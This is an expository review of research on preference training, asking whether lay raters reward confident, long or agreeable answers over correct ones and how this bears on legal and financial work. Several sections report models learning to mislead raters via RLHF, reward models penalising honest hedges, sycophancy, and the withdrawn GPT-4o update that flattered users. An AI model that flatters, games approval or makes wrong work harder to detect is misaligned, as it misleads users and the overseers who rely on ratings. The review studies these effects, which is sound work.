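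Statutes and past decisions settle many legal questions, so a lawyer who doubts a memo can often look up the answer. A valuer can check a growth rate against forecasts and similar companies, but no document contains the true figure. Expert raters should therefore be more accurate on a settled point of law than on the main assumptions of a valuation. The difference shrinks when the law is unsettled or the task is strategic, such as deciding which concession to offer in a negotiation.

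Differences within law can be at least as large as those between law and finance. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) concludes that legal tasks vary greatly in how easy they are to evaluate, depending on how easily somebody can identify the correct answer and observe the relevant information. As a rough illustration, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, tested whether models could reproduce labels that experts had agreed on, using two multiple-choice datasets from each field. Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the experts on 86.5% of items in a dataset about contracts but only 47.0% in one about court decisions. Its scores on the two finance datasets were 59.0% and 71.5%. The two legal scores were therefore almost 40 points apart, although the averages for law and finance differed by less than two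 points. These were labelling tasks for an older model, and some may have been easier to guess than others, but the results show that a single score for law can hide large differences between legal tasks.

Lay raters usually have no reliable way to check the substance of work in either law or valuation. The two fields are less alike for expert raters, who may find a settled point of contract law easier to judge than the quality of a short story. The prediction about uneven progress would be easier to test on parts of a single task than on whole professions. If preference training with lay raters works as the prediction assumes, a model's letters of legal advice should improve in clarity faster than in accuracy.

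## What raters reward when they cannot check an answer

A lay rater who cannot tell which of two legal memos is correct still has to choose one. The third premise is that raters then choose by surface features, so training makes answers more persuasive without making them more correct. Of these features, researchers have mostly studied confident tone, length, and agreement with what the user already believes.

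Raters' preference for a confident tone is easy to confuse with a preference for agreement. Suppose a tenant wrongly tells a model that the law gives a landlord one week to return a deposit. The model can endorse or correct this belief, firmly or cautiously. Raters who like confidence will prefer the firm version of either reply, while those who like agreement will prefer an endorsement, even a cautious one.

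### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in their normal tone, an authoritative tone or an uncertain one. Crowd workers marked the factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The crowd workers generally missed errors, more so in the authoritative texts and less so in the uncertain ones. By the researchers' count, the uncertain texts contained fewer factual errors than the normal ones, but the crowd workers marked more errors in them.

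Another group of workers rated the overall quality of similar texts. Refusing to answer lowered these ratings most, and factual errors lowered them much less. Assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68, though Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether assertiveness made texts seem better or the reverse. These tasks required no professional training, so raters can miss errors in everyday writing too if finding them takes effort.

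Length has a similar effect on trust. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right, with no help beyond the model's explanation. Longer explanations raised their confidence but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones to begin with. Given one right and one wrong answer, each to a different question, they assigned the higher probability to the right one only 59 to 60% of the time. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right one 75 to 78% of the time. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer after reading the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas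 the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

People respond sensibly when a model expresses doubt. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tested the effect of adding hedges to exactly the turns where an AI collaborator was wrong. Acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the correct ones hardly changed. When hedges were instead placed according to the AI's own uncertainty, nearly a third were on correct turns, and people became no better at telling right from wrong.

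Accurate hedges therefore help users but lower approval. Training a model to increase acceptance would reward leaving them out, since each hedge makes raters less likely to accept a wrong answer.

### How much a confident tone reveals

Preferring confident answers can be reasonable, because tone carries some information about whether an answer is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged answers 40.2%. A rater who knew nothing about the subject and judged by tone alone would pick the right answer over a wrong one about 56% of the time.

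That is also the figure the earlier examples assumed for lay raters of company valuations. A rater could reach that accuracy without understanding any of the valuation. But this accuracy disappears under training, because a model can learn to sound sure whether or not it is right. Once it does, the raters' choices no longer indicate which answer is better.

Tone is already a weak guide to correctness, since three-quarters of the wrong answers in that study had no hedge. When a question left out what it referred to, only 27 of the models' 471 answers stated an assumption or noted that something was missing. A client who omits a key fact from a legal question may therefore get an answer that sounds complete.

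### The same preferences in reward models

Raters' preference for confident answers usually affects training only if the reward model reproduces it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models, most of them close to the best available. They took right and wrong answers to knowledge and reasoning questions and began some of them with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure".

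Writing $C$ for a correct answer, $I$ for an incorrect one and $U$ for an expression of uncertainty, they argue that a good reward model should rank the four combinations like this:

$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

All five models preferred a wrong answer stated bluntly to the same answer with a hedge, contrary to the last part of the ranking. They also chose the correct answer over a wrong one 22.6% less often, on average, when the correct answer was hedged. The test does not show whether human raters taught them this preference.

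The effect of length varied more between reward models. On school mathematics problems, an older model favoured correct answers that were nearly 500 words long, but it did no better than chance when right and wrong answers were similar in length. Several newer models tended to favour shorter answers, and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected. Raters' habits therefore do not necessarily carry over unchanged into the reward.

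Fein and colleagues could also reduce the bias against hedging after training. They averaged a reward model's internal activity over hedged answers and over direct ones, and took the difference as a direction $\mathbf{p}$ of length one. They then subtracted from each answer's activity $\mathbf{h}$ the part that lay along this direction:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

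After this change, each model tended to prefer direct answers on questions where it could tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and hedged answers where it could not. The same method did not work well on sycophancy, which suggests that a preference for agreement is not just a preference for confident wording.

### Approval without correctness

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained smaller models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated their answers about as highly as ChatGPT's, but targeted tests showed that the models had learned ChatGPT's style and little of its factual accuracy. The researchers did not train these models on ratings, so the study showed only that raters could mistake style for accuracy.

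*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether preference training exploits this weakness. It used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote a program that had to pass a full set of unit tests. Both models had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

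For the reading task, the team trained the model against two reward models in turn, one built from people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other from general chatbot comparisons. For the programming task, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because their raters mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The programming result therefore comes from training against a weak automatic check that imitates raters.

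People then judged answers the models gave before and after training, without knowing which were which. The reading raters were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who had three minutes per question. The programming raters were 10 computer science or electronic engineering students who knew Python well. They had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests.

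| Measure | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Verdicts that were mistaken, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. On the reading task, the raters also seem to have become less willing to accept correct answers. If about half the answers were wrong, accepting 24 percentage points more of the wrong ones would by itself raise approval by 12 points, but approval rose by only 6 to 9. With the task-specific reward, the raters misjudged more than half of the answers.

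Carelessness does not explain the change. Most individual raters made more mistakes after the models were trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. In general, the trained reading model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and gave evidence that looked better, while the trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow but passed simple tests.

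The programmers' verdicts also provide a rare measurement of shared bias. They correlated at 0.49 with the full tests and 0.63 with one another. If the programmers' errors had been independent, their verdicts would have correlated with one another at about 0.24 (0.49²). They must have made many of the same mistakes, probably because they tried similar tests. At those correlations, averaging the verdicts of any number of such raters could not raise the correlation with the full tests above about 0.62.

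As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with true correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and false acceptance increased much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the larger increase in the original training. The control for the reading task is weaker evidence because it rewarded only the choice of answer, so the training did not encourage better arguments, and raters often said they were unsure.

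### What the model and its judge could see

The reading result has since come under serious criticism. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the model rarely received enough of the passage to answer the question. The software cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. GPT-4o classified about 86 to 88% of the shortened passages as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the passage.

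A model in this position can do little except guess and argue well. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, their model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time. They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose too.

Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human raters. Their result therefore shows that the training can improve correctness, but not whether raters would find the remaining 28% of wrong answers more convincing than before. Similar flaws may also have contributed to the programming result. The software cut about a third of the programming problems short, and a tight limit on output may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be "somewhat surprised"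 if this explained most of the effect.

In a reply published with the critique, the original team defend the missing passages as realistic, because people with little time can't check a long document either. For the prediction about law, this is a reasonable defence of withholding the passage from the reward model, since a lay rater reading a legal memo without access to the cases is in much the same position. It doesn't justify withholding the passage from the model that wrote the answers, because a current model often knows the relevant law.

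The most informative version would give the full passage to the model and withhold it from the judge, but neither team reports running it. The model might then answer correctly more often, since a true answer is often easier to defend, or it might learn to defend whichever answer sounds better. Until someone runs that version, the reading experiment supports the third premise only where both the model and its judge lack the facts. The programming experiment is better evidence that training against a superficial check can make wrong work harder to detect.

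*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern on other tasks. After preference training, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating, up 48% from before. In one of the paper's benchmarks, empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements all became more common. The increase in weasel words suggests that vague wording, as well as confidence, can make a weak answer more acceptable to raters.

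### Agreement with a mistaken user

Sycophancy, unlike a confident tone, depends on what the user has said. Shapira and colleagues point out that a reward can favour agreement with opposite beliefs about the same topic, depending on who is asking. Such a reward pushes the model toward whichever side the user takes.

To measure this, they took questions with known answers and added either a user's mistaken guess or a challenge to the model's first answer. In one prompt, the user suspects that muscle turns into fat without exercise. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored all 128.

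Answers that agreed with the user had a higher average reward than answers that corrected the user on about 30 to 40% of prompts. The preference data therefore discouraged sycophancy on most prompts, but a model that had been through preference training was still more sycophantic overall than the version trained only by imitation.

This design mixes agreement with tone to some extent. The instructions for agreeing answers forbade any hint that the user might be wrong, so those answers would tend to sound confident. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that part of the difference in reward may reflect style, but they cite separate work that controlled for truthfulness and other qualities and still found that raters preferred answers matching a user's beliefs.

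Raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they hold the same mistaken belief as the user. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it. If they are right, the bias would affect ratings that chatbot users give in their own conversations more than ratings from hired workers.

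They also derive a correction, which subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r - \lambda A$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the answer agrees and 0 if it does not. The right $\lambda$ is just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common. For instance, if every agreeing answer scored 0.3 above every correction, $\lambda$ would be 0.3. Earlier work they cite found that a penalty of this kind reduces sycophancy under best-of-n selection. But the developer has to know which beliefs are false, which may require a lawyer when the belief is about a point of law.

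Raters' own condition might add a further bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful work could change what raters reward, perhaps toward answers that offer immediate emotional validation. They distinguish this from sycophancy, because a soothing answer need not endorse any belief. If $s$ stands for a rater's state, the data record an average over states:

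$$\bar{p}(A \text{ beats } B) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\sigma(r_A(s) - r_B(s))\big]$$

In an invented example, raters choose the soothing answer 40% of the time when rested and 80% of the time when strained. If strained raters make 30% of the judgements, the soothing answer wins 52% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to favour it slightly. Raters who share working conditions would tend to shift together, so checking whether they agree would not reveal the problem. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose ways to test this hypothesis but report no experiment.

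### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI released the update in late April 2025 and began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The account therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, but OpenAI said they can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

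Before the release, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, and most of OpenAI's automatic tests looked good. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the model because of the users' response and later called this "the wrong call".

Lay approval seems to have misled the developer here, but the testers' better judgement could have come from exposure to the model as much as from expertise. They were experts in how models should behave, not in law or medicine, and they had spent a good deal of time with the model. Somebody may need many conversations to notice constant flattery, and a user who rates one pleasant answer has little reason to object.

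OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when user tests looked favourable. It had earlier promised to change ChatGPT's training and standing instructions. These measures seem to have had some effect. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to provoke them.

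The fall shows that a developer can counteract raters' preferences once it measures their effect. This may be harder for errors in legal work, because a sycophancy test can use simple questions with known answers, while a test for convincing but unsound legal advice needs lawyers to decide what advice is sound.

### Whether expert work suffers more

The prediction about prose and law holds only if these biases do more damage in expert domains, and hardly anyone has measured that directly. Steyvers and colleagues offer the nearest comparison, using both academic and professional questions and general trivia. Participants were about equally bad at telling right answers from wrong ones in both sets. The models and question formats differed between the sets, and participants couldn't look up the trivia either. Still, the result suggests that raters' ability to judge an answer depends on whether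 they know or can find the correct one, whatever the profession.

The time raters have can matter as much as their expertise. The readers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had the passage and needed no special knowledge, but three minutes was too short to check an argument against it. The programmers, who had relevant expertise, accepted fewer wrong answers than the readers both before and after the model was trained, but their false acceptance still rose by 18 points. Expert raters working quickly could therefore reward surface features too, and careful checks of legal or financial work take far longer than ten minutes.

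There is little evidence from law. In one study, lay readers were slightly more willing to act on legal advice from GPT-4o than from lawyers, but the study neither varied the tone of the advice nor checked whether it was correct. Shapira and colleagues cite several studies of sycophancy in medicine and other high-stakes settings, but their own measurements cover factual questions and don't compare expert subjects with everyday ones.

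Even if raters were equally biased toward surface features in law and in prose, the bias could do more harm in law, because surface features make up more of what a reader wants from prose. This argument applies to writing that states few facts, such as a greeting or a story, but a news summary can mislead its readers just as a legal memo can.

Raters may reward sycophancy even in work that doesn't take an expert to judge. For example, lay raters may well reward a model for praising a user's bad poem, so the model could get better at writing poems while getting worse at criticizing other people's. Lay raters have more chances to share a user's mistake in law, since many people have wrong ideas about contracts or tenancies that a lawyer would be less likely to hold.

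A model's knowledge limits how much more sycophantic training can make it. Under the covariance rule, training cannot make a model agree more often with a false belief that it always corrects at the start. Current models know much more law than those in most of these experiments, so their sycophancy on settled points may increase little. The risk is greater where a model's answers vary, as they probably do on an unsettled legal question or the growth rate to assume in a valuation. Even an expert rater may struggle to tell which of those answers is wrong.

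## What preference training changes when other training is held fixed

Scoring one model just before and just after preference training isolates the effect of that training better than comparing two released models. Several developers of open models now publish such scores by domain, but for standard benchmarks rather than legal memos or company valuations.

### Early comparisons and later evidence

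*Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, uses the term "alignment tax" for losses like those of InstructGPT on reading and translation tests. Later models have not always had such losses. InstructGPT's score fell on DROP, a reading test whose questions often require counting or arithmetic. In the Swiss open models that *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes, preference training lowered the 8-billion-parameter version's DROP score by 0.8 points but raised the 70-billion-parameter version's by 2.8.

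OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4's base model with the finished one on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the finished model 74.0%. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, got worse. On a sample of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points. Both comparisons reflect everything OpenAI did after pretraining, including imitation training.

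Newer results on exam questions look different. Preference training alone raised the open model Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct from 71.7 to 79.4 on AGIEval, which draws partly on American college and law-school admission tests. OpenAI had included worked examples in GPT-4's prompts, while Olmo's developers gave none, so GPT-4's base model may already have had some of the help that training provides. Some later evidence also concerns how models handle the limits of their knowledge. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) checked a smaller Olmo model's factual claims after each training stage and found that preference training increased the number of supported claims and refusals.

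In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained one open model on many preference datasets. Better data improved chat-style instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%, but factual knowledge hardly changed. Larger reward models improved mathematics by up to 5% and had little effect elsewhere. These results fit the view that preference training mainly affects how a model presents its answers. Some more recent open models complicate that view because they improved a great deal at mathematics.

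### The same model before and after

*Olmo 3* (2025) provides the most detailed record. After pretraining, the Olmo team trained its models with imitation, then direct preference optimisation, then verifiable-reward training. They made "Instruct" models for ordinary chat and "Think" models that reason at length before answering. The Apertus team instead put a reinforcement-learning stage before the preference stage.

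The table gives the change in each score, in percentage points, from the preference stage alone.

| Domain and test | What decides the score | Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Olmo 3 32B Think | Apertus 1.5 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat preference (AlpacaEval) | A model judge's choice between two answers | +27.5 | +21.5 | +9.5 | +33.5 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | A program | −0.4 | +0.3 | −3.3 | −1.0 |
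| General knowledge (MMLU) | An answer key | +2.9 | +2.0 | −0.1 | +5.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | An answer key | +6.6 | +7.9 | +1.9 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | An answer key | +12.2 | +14.5 | +0.3 | +7.0 |
| Code (HumanEval, or HumanEval+ for Olmo) | Unit tests | +4.9 | +3.1 | +1.6 | −3.2 |

Chat preference rose most in every column. None of the scores came from lay raters, but chat preference is the only row scored by a judge's preference. The table therefore can't show how much of its larger gain came from the domain and how much from the scoring method.

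Instruction following fits the prediction poorly. IFEval uses instructions such as a word limit or a required phrase, which a lay reader could check as easily as a program can. IFEval scores either barely changed or fell while chat preference rose, although both should have risen if ease of judgement were enough. Most IFEval scores were already above 80%, which limited the possible gain. On IFBench, a harder test of the same kind, Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct improved by 6.6 points and the Think model fell by 2.6.

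Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing domains when some scores start near the top, and odds, the number of successes per failure, partly correct for this. For Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, preference training multiplied the odds of winning a chat comparison by 3.2. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, the score rose from 12.7% to 35.2%, which multiplies the odds by 3.7. The odds rose by a factor of 2.2 on MATH, 1.4 on code and 1.2 on general knowledge. By this measure, the largest gain was on AIME, where few lay raters could judge the work.

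Some of the smaller changes in the table are probably noise. When the Olmo team repeated its tests, scores typically varied by about 1.5 points on GPQA, 1.2 on AlpacaEval, 0.9 on IFEval and 0.2 on MMLU. The two Instruct models' changes on IFEval are well within that range, but their gains on MMLU are not.

Choosing among training runs by their test scores can also inflate the gains. The Apertus team guarded against this by keeping six tests out of development. Preference training raised the 70-billion-parameter model's average by 5.9 points on the development tests but only 0.7 on the held-out tests. The smaller model gained 5.5 points on the development tests and 2.4 on the held-out tests. The held-out tests included no chat, so a different mix of skills explains some of the gap. But the larger model's score also fell by 3.8 points on a held-out version of GSM8K, a set of school math problems,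 while its score on the ordinary version hardly changed.

Coding results depended heavily on the test conditions. Preference training lowered the larger Apertus model's HumanEval score by 3.2 points when the model answered directly and raised it by 22.2 points when it reasoned first. But the preceding reinforcement-learning stage had cut the reasoning-mode score by 27.5 points, so preference training recovered part of that loss.

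Average gains can be small in models that already reason well after imitation training. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports an average score across 12 tests of 71.6 before preference training, 72.7 after it, and 73.2 for the finished model. Most of the improvement in this average came before preference training.

In the last training stage of Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, which used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on a mixture of mathematics, code and chat, the model's AIME score rose from 35.2% to 67.8%, while its chat score fell from 69.7% to 59.8%. However, the Olmo team found that reinforcement learning generally worked better when it started from the preference-trained model than from the imitation-trained one. Comparing scores before and after preference training can therefore understate what it contributes to the finished model.

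### How the choice of preference data changes the gains

Olmo's preference data came from models rather than lay raters. In many pairs, the preferred answer came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and nobody compared the two answers. In others, GPT-4.1 judged answers from several models. The larger model is right more often in almost every subject, so the pairs based on model size contain information about correctness even where a lay reader could not judge it.

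The team compared these sources on one development model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-judged pairs raised its chat score by 23.2 points and its MATH score by 7.1. Pairs of strong and weak answers raised chat by 22.3 and MATH by 13.6. General knowledge rose by about one point with either source. Switching from the GPT-judged pairs to the strong and weak pairs nearly doubled the gain in mathematics and left the gain in chat almost unchanged.

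The account based on rater accuracy would predict roughly this result if GPT-4.1 judged chat well and mathematics less well. But both the answers and the method of choosing between them differed, and the team did not measure how accurate either method was. The stronger model's answers may simply have shown more working.

Length accounts for some of the gains in reasoning. Both kinds of preferred answer tended to be longer than the rejected ones, so the trained models wrote more, and longer working helps with mathematics problems. When the Olmo team limited the difference in length between preferred and rejected answers in its chat data to 100 tokens, scores on MATH and AIME fell, but team members almost always preferred the shorter answers. They kept the limit, and the 7-billion-parameter model performed better after verifiable-reward training.

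Having more examples from a domain did not guarantee improvement in it. Code made up about 16% of the prompts in the Instruct models' preference data and mathematics about 10%, yet mathematics improved more, and adding more code prompts lowered code scores. The team attributes this to how much the two answers in each pair differed in quality. When it first tried to update its data, using a better judge and better models to write the answers, the new data worked no better than the old, apparently because both answers were usually good. Performance improved once the team included answers from weaker models and used the worst answer as the rejected one.

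This fits the selection formula, in which the gain depends on both rater accuracy and how much the outputs vary in quality. Accurate raters of legal memos may therefore produce little gain if every memo they compare has the same strengths and omissions.

A smaller model shows a pattern closer to the original prediction. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.9-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Bilibili. On an internal test with a three-point scale, preference training raised scores by 0.12 in writing and 0.04 on open-ended questions. Scores in mathematics and reasoning rose by only 0.01, and knowledge scores fell by 0.10. The team concluded that "tasks whose evaluation criteria are discriminative rather than enumerable" gain most, meaning tasks where people can tell better from worse but cannot list the right answers.

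That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. The preference data targeted writing, instruction following and safety, so writing had an advantage regardless of how easy it is to judge. The test also had just over 300 prompts across five categories, too few to put much weight on differences this small.

### What models learn from people's choices

Experiments with human ratings provide more evidence about lay raters, although they rarely measure correctness. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) took a Llama model that Meta had already put through preference training and trained it further on ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Two years after giving their ratings, 530 of them talked with four models without knowing which was which. One was the starting model, one had learned from everybody's ratings, and one also adapted to each person's own ratings. The fourth had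 no new training but received information about the person in its prompt.

Participants chose the starting model's first answer 22.0% of the time, compared with 28.5% for the model trained on pooled ratings and 31.8% for the personalised version. First answers averaged about 355 characters for both trained models and 306 for the starting model. Participants tended to choose longer answers, with the odds rising by a factor of 1.57 for every 100 extra characters. Adjusting for length removed much of the pooled model's advantage over the starting model.

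The team then had a language model score every conversation on several traits from 1 to 10. The two versions trained on ratings scored 0.50 higher than the other models on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (behaving like a friend rather than a tool) and 0.46 higher on specificity (concrete, tailored content). Participants tended to give higher ratings to conversations that scored higher on each trait, even among conversations of similar length. Multiplying each increase by the strength of that association gives an associated rating difference of about 2.2 points on a 100-point scale for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking.

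These are correlations, so the division is rough, but it suggests that training on people's ratings added useful content along with flattery. The conversations covered personal values, controversial subjects, emotional wellbeing and whatever else participants chose. The results show that preference training increases what people reward, as the first premise requires, but not whether the models' factual answers became more or less accurate.

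In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) tried to separate the qualities that people reward. They took 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena, had GPT-4o infer the reasons behind each, and grouped the reasons into 21 categories. They then trained two small models separately on the choices in each category. A model judge scored the results on a scale from −3 to +3. Concision, engagement and humour improved by 0.33 to 0.74 in both models. Accuracy did not change significantly in either.

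The researchers suggest that their training method, which adjusts a small set of added weights, suits style better than facts. Accuracy was a reason for 28.5% of the choices and humour for only 1.4%, so a shortage of examples is not a good explanation. Alternatively, the choices that GPT-4o attributed to accuracy may not have depended on the facts, because its instructions asked for "stylistic" reasons. The model judge may also have missed improvements in accuracy. Clarity, the most common category, became worse in one of the models, so the results don't divide cleanly between style and substance.

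Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tested the effect of Chatbot Arena data more directly by fine-tuning one model on several data mixtures. Raising the share of arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts and scored by a model judge. Scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge, did not improve. The experiment varied the fine-tuning data rather than adding a preference stage, but it shows that a model can improve substantially on one kind of preference test without showing greater knowledge.

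A judge's scores can also rise when hardly any other measure does. *AD4EDU* (2026) trained models to describe the visual content of university lectures. In direct comparisons, preference training brought no clear improvement over imitation. Only a model judge using a rubric ranked the preference-trained version first, with 6.32 points against 5.37.

Preference training can increase an unwanted trait without lay raters having favored it. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), sycophantic agreement more than doubled in Olmo 3 7B at the preference stage and persisted through verifiable-reward training. Training only on pairs that ranked a stronger model's answer above a weaker model's produced more of it than training only on GPT-judged pairs. No person had chosen the stronger model's answers for being agreeable. The stronger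 model may have been more sycophantic than the weaker one, in which case training on these pairs would have increased sycophancy while improving mathematics. Sycophancy after preference training is therefore weak evidence about what human raters like.

### Knowledge from pretraining

Domains could improve at different rates even if every rater were perfect. A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, and the web contains many good essays but few good company valuations that show their working. On this explanation, preference training does little for valuation because the model has little skill at it to bring out.

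The amounts of data make this plausible. Olmo 3 32B was pretrained on about 6 trillion tokens, while the preference stage for the Instruct models used about 260,000 pairs of answers. The base model already scored 76.2% on MMLU. The 32B Instruct model scored 79.0% after imitation training, 81.9% after preference training and 80.9% at the end. The base model was tested under different conditions, so the gain from 76.2% to 79.0% is only approximate, but most of the knowledge was clearly present before preference training.

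Pretraining can also move domains unevenly. Near the end of pretraining, the Olmo team trained its 7-billion-parameter model on another 100 billion tokens of selected text, an increase of less than 2%. Its average score rose from 23.5 to 59.8 on mathematics tests and from 19.8 to 31.9 on code, but its MMLU score rose only from 62.3 to 66.9. In a more controlled experiment, the Index team compared two versions of one model that differed only in whether 7% of the text in the last phase of pretraining consisted of instructions and answers. Including them raised the MMLU score from 43.8 to 51.2 and the score on school mathematics problems from 12.8 to 28.9. Neither change involved a rater's judgement, yet both had larger effects than most of the preference training in the table.

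If preference training only brings out existing knowledge, it should make a model more reliable without greatly expanding the set of problems it can solve. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) found this pattern in logical reasoning that a program can check. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 7,213 problems at least once both before and after preference training. Only the preference-trained version solved another 25, and only the earlier version solved another 8. In a larger model, preference training added 4.6 percentage points to the share of answers that the checker verified as correct.

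Olmo's preference-trained Think model did better on AIME problems than the imitation-trained one, even when each had 32 attempts. If imitation training had already made every solution easy to find, the difference should have nearly disappeared. The result shows that preference training can do more than turn occasional successes into regular ones, but it doesn't prove that the training created a new ability, because the difference may still disappear with hundreds of attempts.

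*Represented but misread* (2026) compares the internals of base models with those of their later versions, including Olmo after each training stage. It argues that later training changes how models "read out what they represent". If so, the pretraining account is compatible with large performance gains from later training, because a model may hold information that it does not yet use well.

Any rater is limited by what the model doesn't know. Comparing two answers about one football match gives the model no information about another match, so it may be no better informed after raters have picked the more accurate answer thousands of times. Likewise, rating its memos on a statute it has never read may not teach it what the statute says. Raters could still reward it for admitting the gap or looking up the law, and for general habits, such as checking for exceptions, that help with statutes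 it does know.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The simplest test of the prediction would train one model on lay ratings in each domain. If the memos then improved less than the essays, the cause might be poor ratings or the model's lack of legal knowledge. The experiment needs a second set of raters to distinguish between these explanations.

A developer could start with four copies of a model that has finished imitation training. Two would train on pairs of essays, one using lay readers' choices and the other using trained writers' choices. The other two would train on pairs of legal memos, one using lay readers' choices and the other using lawyers' choices. Within each domain, both groups of raters would judge the same pairs. The other controls would match those of the simpler test, and separate experts would again grade the results blind.

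If $G$ is the gain in those grades, the quantity of interest is

$$D = (G_{\text{law, expert}} - G_{\text{law, lay}}) - (G_{\text{prose, expert}} - G_{\text{prose, lay}})$$

Suppose the essays gain 8 points with lay raters and 10 with trained writers, while the memos gain 2 with lay raters and 9 with lawyers. $D$ is then 5, and poor lay judgement accounts for most of the memos' slow progress. If the memos instead gain only 4 points with lawyers, $D$ is zero. Better ratings would then help the memos no more than the essays, and the memos' smaller gain would need another explanation, such as pretraining.

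Even with lawyers as raters, a low gain could mean either that the model lacks the necessary skill or that the raters misjudge the memos. To find out which, the developer could have the original model write 50 memos for each prompt and pay a panel of lawyers to pick the best one. If even the best memo is poor, the model lacks the skill. If it is good but a single lawyer often fails to choose it, rater accuracy is still the obstacle. Adding legal text to the end of pretraining and repeating the preference stage would directly test whether a lack of skill was limiting the gain.

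None of these studies made the comparison in law or finance. The nearest results come from tasks a computer can check. When Olmo's team varied the source of preferences, the gain in mathematics changed much more than the gain in chat. Wen and colleagues found that programs became more correct when true correctness replaced a weak check.

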